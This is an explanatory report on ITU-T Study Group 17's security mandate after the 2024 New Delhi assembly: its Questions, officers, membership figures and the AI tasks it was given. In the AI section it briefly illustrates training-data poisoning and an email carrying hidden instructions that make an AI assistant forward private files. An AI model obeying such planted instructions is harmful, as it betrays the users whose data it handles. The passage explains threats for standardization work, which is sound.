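# ITU-T Study Group 17 in 2025-2028: its security mandate after the New Delhi assembly and the place of AI in it

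## What Study Group 17 is and what mandate the New Delhi assembly gave it

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Its standardization sector, ITU-T, writes technical standards, called Recommendations, for networks and the services that run over them. Recommendations are voluntary unless a country adopts them into law. Study Group 17 (SG17) handles ITU-T's security work. Its subjects range from the digital certificates that identify websites to the protection of messages between cars.

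ITU-T has ten study groups, each a standing body of experts for one field. Every four years the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) decides which groups exist, what each covers and who chairs it. The latest assembly, WTSA-24, met in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024 and set the programme for 2025-2028. ITU's *WTSA-24 snapshot report* (2024) counted 164 countries and 3,700 participants, some of whom were there for conferences held alongside the assembly. Between assemblies the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) oversees the work programme and can restructure the study groups if the field changes.

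A study group divides its work into Questions, each a defined area of study with its own text and tasks. Q6/17, for instance, is Question 6 of SG17. Experts draft standards under a Question, and a draft that the group has agreed to develop is called a work item.

A finished draft can take one of two routes to approval. ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2024) contain the rules for both in Resolution 1, whose 2022 version the New Delhi assembly left unchanged, and Recommendation A.8, which covers the faster route. The traditional approval process (TAP) is meant for texts with regulatory or policy consequences. The study group "determines" that a draft is mature, ITU's secretariat consults the member states, and the group takes the final decision at a later meeting. Under the alternative approval process (AAP), the usual route for technical texts, the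 group "consents" to a draft and the secretariat opens a short comment period. If nobody raises a substantive point, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. A "determined" or "consented" text is therefore close to becoming a standard but still awaits approval.

### How Resolution 2 builds a mandate

ITU's *Resolution 2* (2024) divides the work among the study groups. It dates from 1993, and every assembly since has revised it. Under it, a study group's mandate consists of a general area of responsibility, within which the group may write new Recommendations and amend existing ones, and a set of Questions, which must be compatible with that area and "results-oriented".

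The New Delhi assembly added the words about writing new Recommendations. In ITU's *Resolution 2* (2022), the version from the previous assembly in Geneva, the same clause covered only amending existing ones. Taken literally, that would have stopped SG17 from starting any new Recommendations. That cannot have been the intent, because an annex to the same document made SG17 responsible for "developing the core Recommendations on ICT [information and communication technology] security". The New Delhi change looks more like a drafting correction than a new power.

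For SG17 the assembly described the job in three layers. Part 1 of Annex A sets out the general area of study. Part 2 names the subjects on which each group leads for the whole of ITU-T, and SG17 has three such roles:

- security;
- identity management, meaning the ways a system establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection;
- directory, public key infrastructure (PKI), formal languages and object identifiers.

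A directory is a structured store of names and their attributes. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the system of certificates that ties a cryptographic key to a named person, firm or machine. Formal languages are exact notations for describing data and protocols, and object identifiers are globally unique numbers for things such as algorithms.

In January 2026 a TSAG working party concluded that a lead group coordinates the others "without authoritative power" over them, according to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026). SG17 can convene and advise other groups, but it cannot block their security standards. The assembly had doubts about lead roles, and told TSAG to study whether they work and to report to the next assembly.

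Annex B adds "points of guidance" for drafting the Questions, mostly on subjects that several groups share. Under ITU's 2024 text, SG17 is to coordinate security work across all the study groups, cooperating with seven that are listed by number. It is also responsible for the "core" standards on matters such as security architecture, incident handling and a model of identity management that does not depend on any particular network technology. Another annex assigns existing Recommendations to the groups responsible for them, and SG17 has most of the X-series, which contains ITU-T's main security standards.

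SG17 wrote much of its mandate itself. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2024) records that the group approved its proposed title, mandate, lead roles and points of guidance, along with a structure of 12 Questions, at an online plenary on 11 and 12 July 2024. ITU's *Resolution 2* compilation (2024) then presented all the groups' proposals to the New Delhi assembly, together with TSAG's suggested amendments. In *Committee 4* (2024), a summary of the outcome for the assembly's programme committee, Martin Adolph of the ITU secretariat noted that the changes came mostly from the study groups' own preparatory work. The assembly approved the groups' Questions as proposed, with one exception.

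The mandate may also change during the four years, since the assembly noted that structure and responsibilities can change between its meetings. TSAG has made such changes before, altering the mandate of Study Group 5 in 2009 and creating Study Group 20 in 2015.

### Seven areas of work

Part 1 of Annex A divides SG17's field into seven areas of very unequal size. *Security model, framework, architecture and lifecycle* covers the design of a secure system as a whole, from development to operation. It includes zero trust, a model in which a network doesn't trust a user or device just because it is already inside, and checks each request for access. It also includes the security of software supply chains, where an attacker can get in through a component that somebody else wrote.

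*Cybersecurity and service* covers attacks and the organisations that handle them, such as incident response teams, which receive reports of attacks and coordinate the repair. It also covers ransomware, spam and the exchange of threat intelligence. *Security management* covers how an organisation runs its information security, along with identity and authentication. It includes telebiometrics, the use of fingerprints and other bodily measurements to recognise people over a network. The assembly also put technical solutions for child online protection under this heading, although they are a slightly odd fit.

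*End-device, edge, network, cloud and application security* has by far the longest list, ranging from smartphones and factory control systems to 6G, satellites and digital financial services. It also includes vehicle communication, or V2X, where a car that receives a warning of sudden braking ahead must immediately verify that the message is genuine. The assembly also adopted a separate resolution on vehicular communications, in which, as Adolph reported, it instructed SG17 to foster work on their security.

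*Data protection techniques* concern information that identifies a person. One of them, differential privacy, adds calibrated random noise to statistics so that the published result reveals very little about any individual in the data. *New and emerging security technologies* include quantum-based security, distributed ledgers and several kinds of advanced cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can let people prove that they are over 18 without disclosing their date of birth. This category also contains the assembly's main wording on AI for SG17.

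The oldest part of SG17's portfolio, and perhaps the most widely used, is its work on *open systems interconnection and technical languages*. SG17 maintains the X.500 series on directories, which includes X.509, the certificate format used in encrypted web connections. It also maintains ASN.1, a notation for describing data so that machines from different makers can read it the same way.

### Security by ICTs, security for ICTs, and the other groups

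The phrases "providing security by ICTs" and "ensuring security for ICTs", which the assembly carried over from 2022, apply across these areas. The assembly did not define them. Security *for* ICTs most naturally means protecting the technology itself, as when a standard sets out how to secure a mobile network against intrusion. Security *by* ICTs most naturally means using the technology to provide protection, as with an automated system that detects malware or a digital identity that lets a bank recognise its customer. Many standards do both, and nothing in SG17's mandate depends on which category a standard falls into.

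The other half of that sentence is new and matters more in practice. After making both kinds of security major study areas for SG17, the assembly recognised that other study groups "may study security aspects within their mandates". ITU's 2022 text already had Study Group 11 working on the security of signalling protocols, Study Group 13 on cloud security, and Study Group 20 on the security, privacy and trustworthiness of the Internet of Things (connected sensors, appliances and machines). But in 2022 these responsibilities appeared mostly in the guidance of Annex B. In 2024 the assembly wrote the recognition into SG17's own general area, and moved Study Group 20's responsibility for security and trustworthiness into that group's general area as well. SG17 remained the lead group on security, but the other groups' right to work on it was now better documented.

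### What changed from the 2022 mandate

The general area that ITU published for SG17 in 2022 was a few paragraphs long, and most of it was a single long list. The New Delhi version is several times longer. These are the main differences in the general area, lead roles and guidance, excluding those about AI.

| Subject | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's task | Building confidence and security in the use of ICTs | Developing standards to enhance confidence, security and trust |
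| Third lead role | Languages and description techniques | Directory, PKI, formal languages and object identifiers |
| Design of systems | Security architecture and framework; supply chain | Adds zero trust, security automation and the whole lifecycle; stresses software in the supply chain |
| Attacks and response | Threats, spam, incident handling, digital forensics | Adds ransomware, targeted attacks and incident response teams; drops digital forensics |
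| Personal data | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Adds named techniques, such as differential privacy and synthetic data |
| Cryptography | "Quantum-based security" in general terms | Adds quantum key distribution, post-quantum algorithms, zero-knowledge proofs and others by name |
| Networks and uses | 5G and beyond, smart cities, social networks and others | Adds 6G, satellite networks, autonomous driving, metaverse and digital twins; drops social networks |
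| Children | Not mentioned | Technical solutions for child online protection |

Much of this is just a list of subjects. Listing a subject in Annex A does not start a standard, but it gives members text to cite when they propose a work item or when another group says the item belongs elsewhere. Leaving a subject out matters even less. For example, a proposal on digital forensics could probably still fit under incident handling, which remains in the mandate.

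The new third lead role is also less of a change than it appears. SG17 was already responsible for directories and PKI in 2022, since its general area mentioned directories and the guidance added PKI, but neither was among its lead roles. Those roles included "languages and description techniques" and gave little indication that the group maintained the standard for web certificates.

The most consequential addition may be the word "trust", which now appears in the opening sentence of SG17's mandate. Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, already had "trusted ICT" in its general area, and Study Group 20 had the trustworthiness of connected devices and cities, so all three groups could now claim the subject under their own mandates.

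### The WTSA-24 Actions

The assembly anticipated this conflict. Alongside its resolutions, it adopted fifteen shorter instructions, four of which name SG17. ITU's *WTSA-24 Actions* (2025) sets them out in full.

Action 10 concerns identity management and verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements, such as a diploma or a licence, that a holder can present and a recipient can check. It followed a proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, the region's intergovernmental telecommunications body. The assembly instructed SG17 to "continue to develop" the necessary Recommendations, supplements and technical reports, and encouraged it to look for new topics in this area. Action 13, also based on an Asia-Pacific proposal, covers post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand an attacker with a quantum computer. SG17 is to produce standards and guidance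 that promote migration to these algorithms in telecommunication networks.

In January 2026 ITU listed Action 10 as started, because of a rewritten Question on digital identity, and Action 13 as "not started". The second entry is hard to take literally, because the assembly had told SG17 to *continue* its post-quantum work and the same report refers to existing joint meetings on quantum resistance. SG17 wanted to make those meetings more formal, but TSAG declined and recommended keeping the existing arrangements. The entry probably reflects how TSAG tracks its action list more than whether experts were working on the subject.

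The other two instructions are about boundaries between study groups. In Action 7, the assembly told SG17 and Study Group 20 to set up a mechanism "to determine a demarcation line on the topic of IoT security" (Internet of Things). In Action 8, it told study groups including 13, 17 and 20 to deliberate together on "trust" and "trustworthiness", but did not ask them to divide the topic.

After its April 2025 meeting, SG17 sent TSAG two liaison statements asking for joint correspondence groups, one on device security (ITU, 2025) and one on trust. TSAG created both groups in May. The device security group had one convener from each side and met twice, in September and December. ITU's *Progress report of the Joint Correspondence Group on IoT Security (JCG-IoTSec)* (2026) says the group's members reached a first understanding that SG17 generally takes "horizontal" security, which applies whatever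 the device is for, and Study Group 20 takes sector-specific security. On that reading, a general method for authenticating sensors would go to SG17, and rules for sensors in a city's water system would go to Study Group 20. Where the two areas overlap, the members wanted joint work and no restriction on what either study group was already doing. They planned to map all current work items and meet four more times by June 2026.

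At its meeting of 26-30 January 2026, TSAG closed both joint groups after what ITU's *Joint Correspondence Groups (JCGs)* page calls "a short period of experimentation", and returned the coordination to the study groups. ITU's documents differ slightly on Action 7. The draft report lists the action as closed, with the two chairs continuing to coordinate, while the notice to the study groups, ITU's *LS/o on the closure of Joint Correspondence Groups on IoT Security (JCG-IoTSec)* (2026), encourages the chairs to reach consensus on implementing it. The assembly had asked for a demarcation line, but the joint group had produced only a rule of thumb when it closed.

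Trust proved harder. The joint group's ITU terms of reference began with a discussion of what the concept means in telecommunications. Meanwhile, the study groups kept starting separate work. ITU's log of liaison statements shows that SG17 announced a report on trustworthy metaverses in April 2025 and Study Group 13 announced a guideline for its trust standards in July. SG17 then proposed that it should lead on trust across ITU-T, but Study Group 20 objected. Its chair argued in a written statement that a single lead was premature, because people who run cities and public services experience trust as safety, accountability and predictable behaviour, which no single technical layer can provide. The chair also warned against any lead role that worked as "a gatekeeping or pre-screening mechanism" for other groups' drafts.

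According to ITU's report of the meeting, the compromise made SG17 the coordinator of Action 8 but not the lead group on trust. Study Groups 13 and 20 can still write standards on trust within their own scope, and a dispute that the three chairs cannot settle goes to the TSAG working party. SG17 was to report back in May and September 2026. On 1 June, Study Group 20 was still writing to the other two groups about how the coordination should work, in ITU's *LS/i on coordination mechanisms between SG20, SG17, and SG13 on Trust* (2026).

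## The Questions, the officers and the members who write the texts

SG17 settled most of its programme for 2025-2028 before the New Delhi assembly. According to ITU's *Mar24 summary* (2024), the group could finish the work either at a nine-day meeting outside Geneva that summer, if a member state offered to host it, or at a two-day online plenary in July and a week-long meeting in Geneva in September. The second plan went ahead. In July, the group approved its twelve proposed Questions. ITU recorded that the group also asked TSAG to endorse new texts for Questions 1 and 15 immediately, so that both could apply in September without waiting for the assembly.

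According to ITU, SG17 agreed its mandate and Question texts for the new period at the September meeting and approved the revised Question 1. It also set up a correspondence group, which works between meetings, to look at restructuring, even though the assembly had yet to approve the new structure.

The assembly made one exception to the study groups' proposals. Whether or not that exception concerned SG17, the group ended up with as many Questions as it had proposed, under the numbers it was already using.

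### The twelve Questions

SG17 began the period with four working parties of three Questions each, according to *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17* (2026), a slide deck by the group's chair, Arnaud Taddei. The table uses the titles on those slides. Its last column lists the revisions that ITU's summaries and circulars mention up to June 2026.

| Question | Title | Working party | Revisions |
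|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security standardization strategy, incubation and coordination | 3 | New title and text, September 2024 |
| 2 | Security architecture and network security | 2 | |
| 3 | Telecommunication information security management and security services | 3 | New text, May 2025; merged into Question 10, April 2026 |
| 4 | Cybersecurity and countering spam | 3 | |
| 6 | Security for telecommunication services, Internet of Things, digital twin and metaverse | 2 | Longer title for 2025-2028 |
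| 7 | Secure application services | 4 | New text, April 2026 |
| 8 | Cloud computing and big data infrastructure security | 4 | SG17 agreed an update, June 2026 |
| 10 | Identity management and telebiometrics architecture and mechanisms | 1 | "Management of digital identity" from May 2025; absorbed Question 3, April 2026 |
| 11 | Generic technologies to support secure applications | 1 | |
| 13 | Intelligent transport system and connected autonomous vehicle security | 2 | |
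| 14 | Distributed ledger technology security | 4 | |
| 15 | Quantum-based security | 1 | SG17 sent TSAG a new text, July 2024 |

The clearest change of scope between the two periods is in Question 6. Its 2022-2024 title ended with the Internet of Things, and ITU has since added digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems) and the metaverse.

The gaps in the numbering come from older mergers. The ITU Association of Japan (2017) still listed a Question 5 on spam, a Question 9 on telebiometrics and a Question 12 on formal languages. Those subjects now belong to Questions 4, 10 and 11.

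Question 1 coordinates security work, keeps a roadmap of existing standards, and runs what ITU calls an "incubation mechanism" for subjects that don't clearly fit under another Question. A draft can start there while members get used to the subject, then move to another Question once it is clear where it belongs. For example, a guideline on auditing software supply chains was under Question 1 in September 2024 and under Question 4 by June 2026. Several early AI drafts also started in Question 1. The newest incubated items include a market study of parental control products and a report on protecting 6G networks against quantum computers.

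### The merger of Questions 3 and 10

In December 2025 SG17 proposed merging Question 3, on how telecommunications organisations manage their information security, into Question 10, on identity. TSAG adopted the merged text in January 2026 and the secretariat consulted member states in February. On 27 April ITU (2026) announced that every reply had been favourable. The same consultation covered the revised Question 7 and a new Question 16 on AI security, so SG17 still has twelve Questions. They are no longer evenly spread across the working parties, as Working Party 4, which received Question 16, now has four and Working Party 3 has two.

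The merged Question, "Management of digital identity, security and services", has 31 study items. Seven clearly come from the security management side, such as how to train security staff or measure an organisation's cybersecurity maturity. Most of the others are about digital wallets, biometrics and credentials, including how to create, delegate and revoke an identity for an AI agent. A footnote limits the scope to standardizing how systems manage a digital identity, not the content of the identity itself.

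The merger probably had more to do with workload than with similarity between the subjects. Experts under Question 3 started only one new work item at each of the two meetings in 2025, out of 40 and 55 for the whole group. Taddei also wanted fewer parallel sessions, because the Questions had used just 56% of their time slots in February 2024. A thirteenth Question would have made it harder to reduce the number of parallel sessions.

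Two working parties also have new names. Working Party 1's title now ends with "for humans and non-humans (Agentic AI)". Working Party 3's title has changed from "Cybersecurity and management, security strategy and coordination" to "Trustworthiness, security strategy and coordination", though the Question on cybersecurity remains.

### The chair and vice-chairs

Taddei works on security strategy at Broadcom, an American chip and software company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, nominated him through Broadcom's European arm. He was a vice-chair in 2022-2024 before taking over as chair from Heung Youl Youm of Korea.

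ITU lists eleven vice-chairs for the new period, seven of them new to the post. The countries and employers below come from the list of previous officers that ITU (2024) prepared for TSAG and from the nominations ITU had published by July 2024. Neither source includes Farkhad Belonogov or Fatah Doumaz.

| Vice-chair | Country and employer | Position before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samir Abdelgawad | Egypt | Already vice-chair |
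| Laial Almansoury | Kuwait | Already vice-chair |
| Afnan Alromi | Saudi Arabia | Already vice-chair |
| Liang Wei | China; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Already vice-chair |
| Takamasa Isohara | Japan; KDDI | New; follows Yutaka Miyake, also of KDDI |
| Preetika Singh | India; Telecommunication Engineering Centre | New; follows Pushpendra Kumar Singh |
| Mahmut Esat Yildirim | Türkiye; Information and Communication Technologies Authority | New; follows Gökhan Evren |
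| Michael Rosa | United States; National Security Agency | New; the last American, Greg Ratta, had left without a replacement |
| Honey Makola | South Africa; Independent Communications Authority | New |
| Farkhad Belonogov | | New |
| Fatah Doumaz | | New |

ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, the union's highest body, set the rules for these appointments in Resolution 208, which ITU reprinted in its call for candidates (ITU, 2024). During an assembly, the heads of delegation are supposed to agree on one consolidated list, which the assembly then approves. They have to weigh competence against geographical balance and the participation of developing countries. The conference also asked members to nominate more women.

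Nobody may serve more than two terms in the same post. That ruled out Youm as chair, and Miyake, Evren and Wala Turki Latrous of Tunisia as vice-chairs. Time as vice-chair doesn't count towards the limit for a chair, so Taddei could serve two full terms, until about 2032. Pushpendra Kumar Singh and Ghana's Kwadwo Osafo-Maafo also left, although each had served only one term and Ghana had nominated Osafo-Maafo again.

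The conference also said that each region should have no more than three vice-chairs in a study group. Asia-Pacific's three places went to China, India and Japan, leaving none for Korea, even though Korean members write about a third of SG17's contributions. A footnote allows more vice-chairs for regions with many and very different countries, and the Arab region had four in SG17 in 2022-2024.

SG17 has more freedom with the working parties. Taddei wanted their chairs to come from industry, which he called a "deviation" from the assembly's rules of procedure in his slides. Debora Comparin of Thales, the French defence and technology company, chairs Working Party 1, and Changoh Kim of Korea chairs Working Party 3. ITU names Bret Jordan as chair of Working Party 2 and Zhiyuan Hu as chair of Working Party 4. Two of the chairs are men and two are women, as Taddei wanted.

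These posts also keep experienced people in the group after their terms as vice-chair end. Miyake, now a vice-chair of Working Party 2, previously chaired it with Hu as one of his deputies, according to ITU's page for 2022-2024. Kim already had a role under the old spam Question in 2017. Taddei's criteria also ask for chairs from the "next generation", but SG17 evidently did not take that to exclude experienced members.

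### Who attends and who writes

The officers run the meetings, but most of the material for the standards comes from contributions, the written proposals that members submit. ITU published figures for the last meeting before the assembly, a session of only a week, and for the meetings of April 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. The fractions in these figures presumably come from proposals by members in several countries.

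| | Sept 2024 | April 2025 | Dec 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 374 | 408 | 410 |
| Countries | 47 | 57 | 54 | 54 |
| Contributions | 154 | 189 | 221 | 221 |
| Asia-Pacific | 137 (89%) | 169.5 (90%) | 184 (83%) | 172.9 (78%) |
| China | 64 | 83 | 84.5 | 72.6 |
| Korea | 51 | 67 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 5.5 | 9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |

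ITU's summary for June 2026 gives the Asia-Pacific share as 83%, but 172.9 out of 221 is 78%. The 83% matches the previous meeting's figure and may have been carried over from it.

China and Korea together wrote 79% of the contributions in April 2025 and 68% in June 2026. Taddei's slides describe attendance as "CKJ Dominated", for China, Korea and Japan. That description fits the contributions less well, since India submitted more than Japan at all four meetings.

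Contributions from outside Asia-Pacific rose from 19.5 to 48.1 between April 2025 and June 2026. The UK accounts for 13 of the extra 28.6, and Ukraine, which had none in April 2025, accounts for another 6. African contributions rose from 3 to 8.3, while American contributions fell to one. The country labels may miss some work by American companies, because a multinational can take part through a subsidiary elsewhere, as Taddei's nomination shows. The count also gives a two-page comment the same weight as a complete draft.

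Taddei has made recruiting companies a priority. In December 2025 ITU named Thales, Cognizant, Amazon and Zscaler as new sector members, the category for companies and other organisations that join ITU-T as a whole. It also named Metomic, Logically AI and ServiceNow as new associates, which join a single study group. By June 2026, 13 new members had joined since the New Delhi assembly.

A longer list in Taddei's slides mixes new members with organisations that had become more active, including Google, Microsoft, Vodafone and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The same slides list ServiceNow and Logically AI as "in the pipeline", although ITU had counted them as members three months earlier, so the totals should be read with some caution.

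Taddei is also trying to attract companies that buy security products, expecting vendors to follow their customers. State Street, AXA and JP Morgan sent people to the December meeting. Taddei reports that 40 people attended a workshop in Washington in September 2025, where the organisers had expected no more than ten.

So far the recruitment is clearer in attendance and appointments than in the contribution figures. Thales supplied the chair of Working Party 1, but France's total was 1.5 contributions in December and again in June.

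### Is the ITU the right place for security standards?

In TelecomTV's *What’s the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, a November 2025 interview, the first of several doubts that Patrick Donegan of the research firm HardenStance raised with Taddei was that ITU's main members are states, and states attack each other's networks. Taddei agreed this was a paradox, but argued that the same governments also have to defend themselves and have a lot to lose. SG17's leadership illustrates this, since Rosa's employer, the National Security Agency, both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones.

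As evidence that cooperation works, Taddei said that the United States, Canada and the UK had helped China to establish its AI work items, and that China had helped Western members with standards for sharing threat intelligence. The threat intelligence work later ended without agreement. The standards, STIX and TAXII, already existed outside SG17 and let organisations exchange machine-readable descriptions of attacks. SG17 failed to approve its own versions in September 2024 and abandoned both in June 2026. Taddei had mentioned that some members considered terms such as "threat actor" inappropriate for a UN body, though that may not be why the drafts were abandoned.

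Donegan then argued that other bodies had overtaken the ITU, notably the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. Taddei cited X.509, SG17's standard for web certificates. When Donegan objected that X.509 was decades old, Taddei cited X.1060, a framework for organising a company's cyber defence centre. X.1060 defines 64 services that such a centre might provide. It grew out of work at Symantec, the security company that Broadcom later bought, and a parallel effort in Japan.

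Donegan had covered cybersecurity for more than ten years and had never heard of anyone adopting X.1060. Taddei replied that Donegan was focusing too much on the West. He said Japan had deployed the standard widely, about 30% of African countries had started to adopt it, and some Nordic service providers were using it. Taddei gave no source for the African figure, and he isn't a neutral source himself because he helped create the standard. But Donegan could have missed the adopters if most of them are in places he doesn't cover. Contribution counts don't show which of them is right, because a country can use a standard without helping to write it.

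ITU's figures support Taddei's claim that participation is growing. He was right that attendance in April 2025 broke the record and that there were 40 new work items. In the automatic transcript, he claims 289 contributions and 57 member states, but ITU counted 189 contributions, and 57 countries but 49 member states. Participation has kept growing since then, and the group depends less on Asia. Taddei called the ITU "mostly Asian based" and said that China had asked him to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that the group's standards were global. Western recruitment therefore helps the group's largest contributors as well as Taddei.

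SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new work items proposed in June 2026, up from 55 of 65 the previous December. ITU lists this as a gain in quality, but it could equally mean that the group has become less selective.

In his slides, Taddei proposes a harder test, which is whether a major jurisdiction such as the EU recognises one Recommendation. X.509 may already pass, since Taddei told Donegan that the EU had chosen it for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Recognition of a newer standard such as X.1060 would answer Donegan more convincingly, but SG17 has few Europeans to argue for it in Brussels. The EU and its member states have "little to no presence" in the group, according to the same slides.

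## What the New Delhi texts say about AI and security

The New Delhi assembly dealt with AI and security in two resolutions. Resolution 2 gives SG17 three AI tasks, all in one sentence under *new and emerging security technologies*. Resolution 101, the assembly's first on AI, addresses all the study groups and mentions security only as one item in a list.

### Three AI tasks for SG17

One task is to use AI to strengthen security, often called AI for security. For example, a mobile operator might train a model on normal traffic to detect when thousands of hacked cameras start sending data to the same address. A standard could specify what data such a system needs, or when a person must approve before it cuts off a customer.

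Another task, called security of AI, is to secure AI systems and the applications built on them. Someone who slips false examples into the operator's training data could teach the model to ignore the hacked cameras. An attacker could also get an AI assistant to forward private files by hiding instructions in an email that the assistant will read.

The assembly also told SG17 to counter threats that advances in AI make worse. For example, criminals can clone a voice from a short recording and use it to ask for a bank transfer from someone who may not use AI at all.

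Under this last task the assembly included "unintended consequences of generative AI" (systems that produce text, images, sound or code), but didn't explain the phrase. It fits accidents better than fraud, since a fraudster intends the result. Examples would be a coding assistant that suggests insecure code, or an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot. The distinction matters little, because the broader wording about AI-fuelled threats covers deliberate misuse.

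The same three tasks appear in the guidance of Annex B, where ITU words them differently:

| Task | General area of study (Annex A) | Guidance (Annex B) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for security | How AI can "bolster security measures" | "AI to improve security capabilities" |
| Security of AI | Secure AI systems and AI-based applications "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" | Security for AI "used in telecommunications/ICTs" |
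| Threats fuelled by AI | Counteracting the threats that "AI advances" fuel, including unintended consequences of generative AI | "Implications of generative AI on the threat landscape for telecommunications/ICTs" |

The last row differs most. Under Annex A, SG17 is to counteract threats from any kind of AI, while Annex B mentions only generative AI and its implications. A tool that guesses passwords with an older kind of machine learning would fit Annex A's wording but not Annex B's. Annex A should prevail, since Annex B only offers guidance.

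Annex B also lists many subjects on which SG17 writes the "core" security Recommendations, including smartphones, the metaverse and digital twins, but not AI. The omission was probably an oversight, but if another study group started its own work on AI security, SG17 would have a weaker text to cite than it has for the metaverse.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, notes in its table of the assembly's outcomes, *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), that AI was already part of SG17's work on spam under Question 4 before the new wording.

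### What "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" leaves out

In Annex A, this phrase limits only the security of AI. The other two tasks have no such condition of their own, although SG17's whole mandate concerns security and trust "in the use of telecommunications/ICTs".

How much the phrase excludes depends on what counts as ICT. It excludes almost nothing if any AI system counts as information technology, but on the narrowest reading SG17 may secure only AI that helps to run a network. "In support of" suggests that the AI has to serve a network or a communication service in some way, whereas "used in", the wording in Annex B, only requires the AI to be present.

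SG17's mandate clearly covers a model that reroutes traffic when an undersea cable fails. If an attacker can feed it false reports of congestion, the network itself is harmed, and SG17 can write a standard for preventing that. An offline AI system that sorts fruit on a packing line is clearly outside the mandate. Somebody could tamper with its training images, but the system doesn't support telecommunications in any ordinary sense.

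A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. It supports a telecommunication service when a phone company uses it to diagnose customers' faults, but when a law firm uses it to summarise contracts, the network only carries the questions and answers. A standard for protecting the underlying model would probably be the same in both cases, so writing it only for phone companies would make little sense. SG17 could also avoid the problem by treating the chatbot as a cloud service or an application, since its mandate covers the security of both.

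The phrase is therefore more useful as an argument in a meeting than as a test. A member that dislikes a proposed work item can cite the phrase, and the proposer can usually answer by adding a telecommunication use to the draft.

### Study Group 13 leads on AI, SG17 on security

Study Group 13 has the only lead role with AI in its name: "artificial intelligence, including machine learning for future networks". The role appears to cover AI in future networks rather than AI in general, although the comma allows the broader reading. The group's general area and guidance both concern AI in future networks, such as how to build "network intelligence" into 6G.

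For the rerouting model, Study Group 13 would describe what the model does, what data it receives and how it connects to the rest of the network. SG17 would describe how to protect the training data and how the network can verify that a command came from the model.

In practice the two jobs overlap. Study Group 13's guidance includes network-related aspects of security for 6G. Study Group 20 covers AI-enabled applications for connected devices and the security of those devices, and Study Group 21 covers AI for multimedia and the security of multimedia systems. Each could start a draft on AI security within its mandate.

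No study group has a lead role called "AI security", but SG17 has the best claim to the subject because it leads on security as a whole.

The United States wanted a stronger position for SG17. Its *Proposed Modifications to Resolution 2* (2024) called the group "a centre of excellence on security" and argued for consolidating security topics there. It also recalled that Study Groups 13 and 17 had once agreed on a boundary for cloud computing security, and credited that agreement with helping cloud computing work progress. The assembly adopted the two coordination mechanisms the United States proposed, one on device security and one on trust, as Actions 7 and 8. Nobody seems to have proposed a similar mechanism for AI security, though the cloud agreement would have been an obvious model.

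The same paper opposed a new Study Group 13 Question on "trusted" ICT infrastructures, to which Canada and the United Kingdom had also objected. These objections may explain the one exception the assembly made when it approved the study groups' Questions. The assembly documents listed in ITU's *Contributions* (2024) include a separate paper on the "agreed Questions" for Study Group 13, which the chair of the programme committee issued on 22 October.

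### Resolution 101, clause by clause

In the preamble to ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), the assembly recalled Resolution 214 of the Plenipotentiary Conference, adopted in Bucharest in 2022, under which ITU is to continue its work on AI in relation to telecommunications and ICTs. It also recalled two UN General Assembly resolutions, one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development and one on helping countries build AI skills.

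The assembly also recognised the need for countries, companies and others to discuss the opportunities and challenges of AI in telecommunications, "including aspects of trustworthiness". It noted that AI-enabled telecommunications need robust technical standards to become more efficient, capable and trustworthy, and that many other organisations were already writing AI standards. It considered that AI could help connect more people and achieve the UN's development goals.

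The instructions to the study groups come after all this, and there are only two. "Within their mandates", the groups are to:

- continue applying AI to telecommunications when they write Recommendations, guidelines, best practices and assessment procedures;
- periodically review and update their AI-related Recommendations as the technology changes.

The assembly gave examples of where to apply AI: operation, management, energy, reliability, security, AI-enabled networks and protocols, services, the Internet of Things, and tools that make AI-enabled telecommunications more efficient. It named no study group. Because the instruction is about applying AI, "security" here seems to mean using AI for security. A study group could perhaps treat the security of AI as part of "AI-enabled networks and protocols", but the assembly didn't ask for that directly.

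The assembly also instructed the director of ITU's standardization secretariat to share information about the AI work, particularly with developing countries. The director is to work with the Secretary-General and the directors of ITU's other two sectors to seek cooperation with other organisations, help countries apply AI standards, and support AI for Good, a UN platform for finding practical uses of AI. The assembly invited members to promote ITU's standards, share their experience and take part in an existing working group of the ITU Council, which governs the union between plenipotentiary conferences.

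The word "safety" doesn't appear in the resolution, and "trustworthiness" appears only in the preamble. A preamble doesn't contain instructions, but members can still cite one to justify new work, as the Internet Society points out. A delegate could therefore quote this one in support of a standard on trustworthy AI.

The other resolutions add little for SG17. In the Internet Society's summaries, the most relevant is Resolution 50 on cybersecurity, in which the assembly asked SG17 to study the impact of new technologies and recommend ways to adopt them securely. Those technologies could include AI, but the summary doesn't mention it. In Resolution 92, on mobile networks, the assembly gave the AI work to Study Group 13 and asked SG17 to maintain a roadmap of security standards.

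### Three drafts and a compromise

Resolution 101 grew out of three proposals dated within five days of each other in September 2024. The first came from a group of communications administrations from Russia and other former Soviet states. In the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications' *Draft New Resolution [RCC-AI] (New Delhi, 2024)* (2024), they argued that AI was becoming vital in energy, health care, education and many other fields, and that ITU needed a comprehensive approach to keep up. They wanted the ITU Council to create a working group on AI, but their draft contained no instructions for the study groups.

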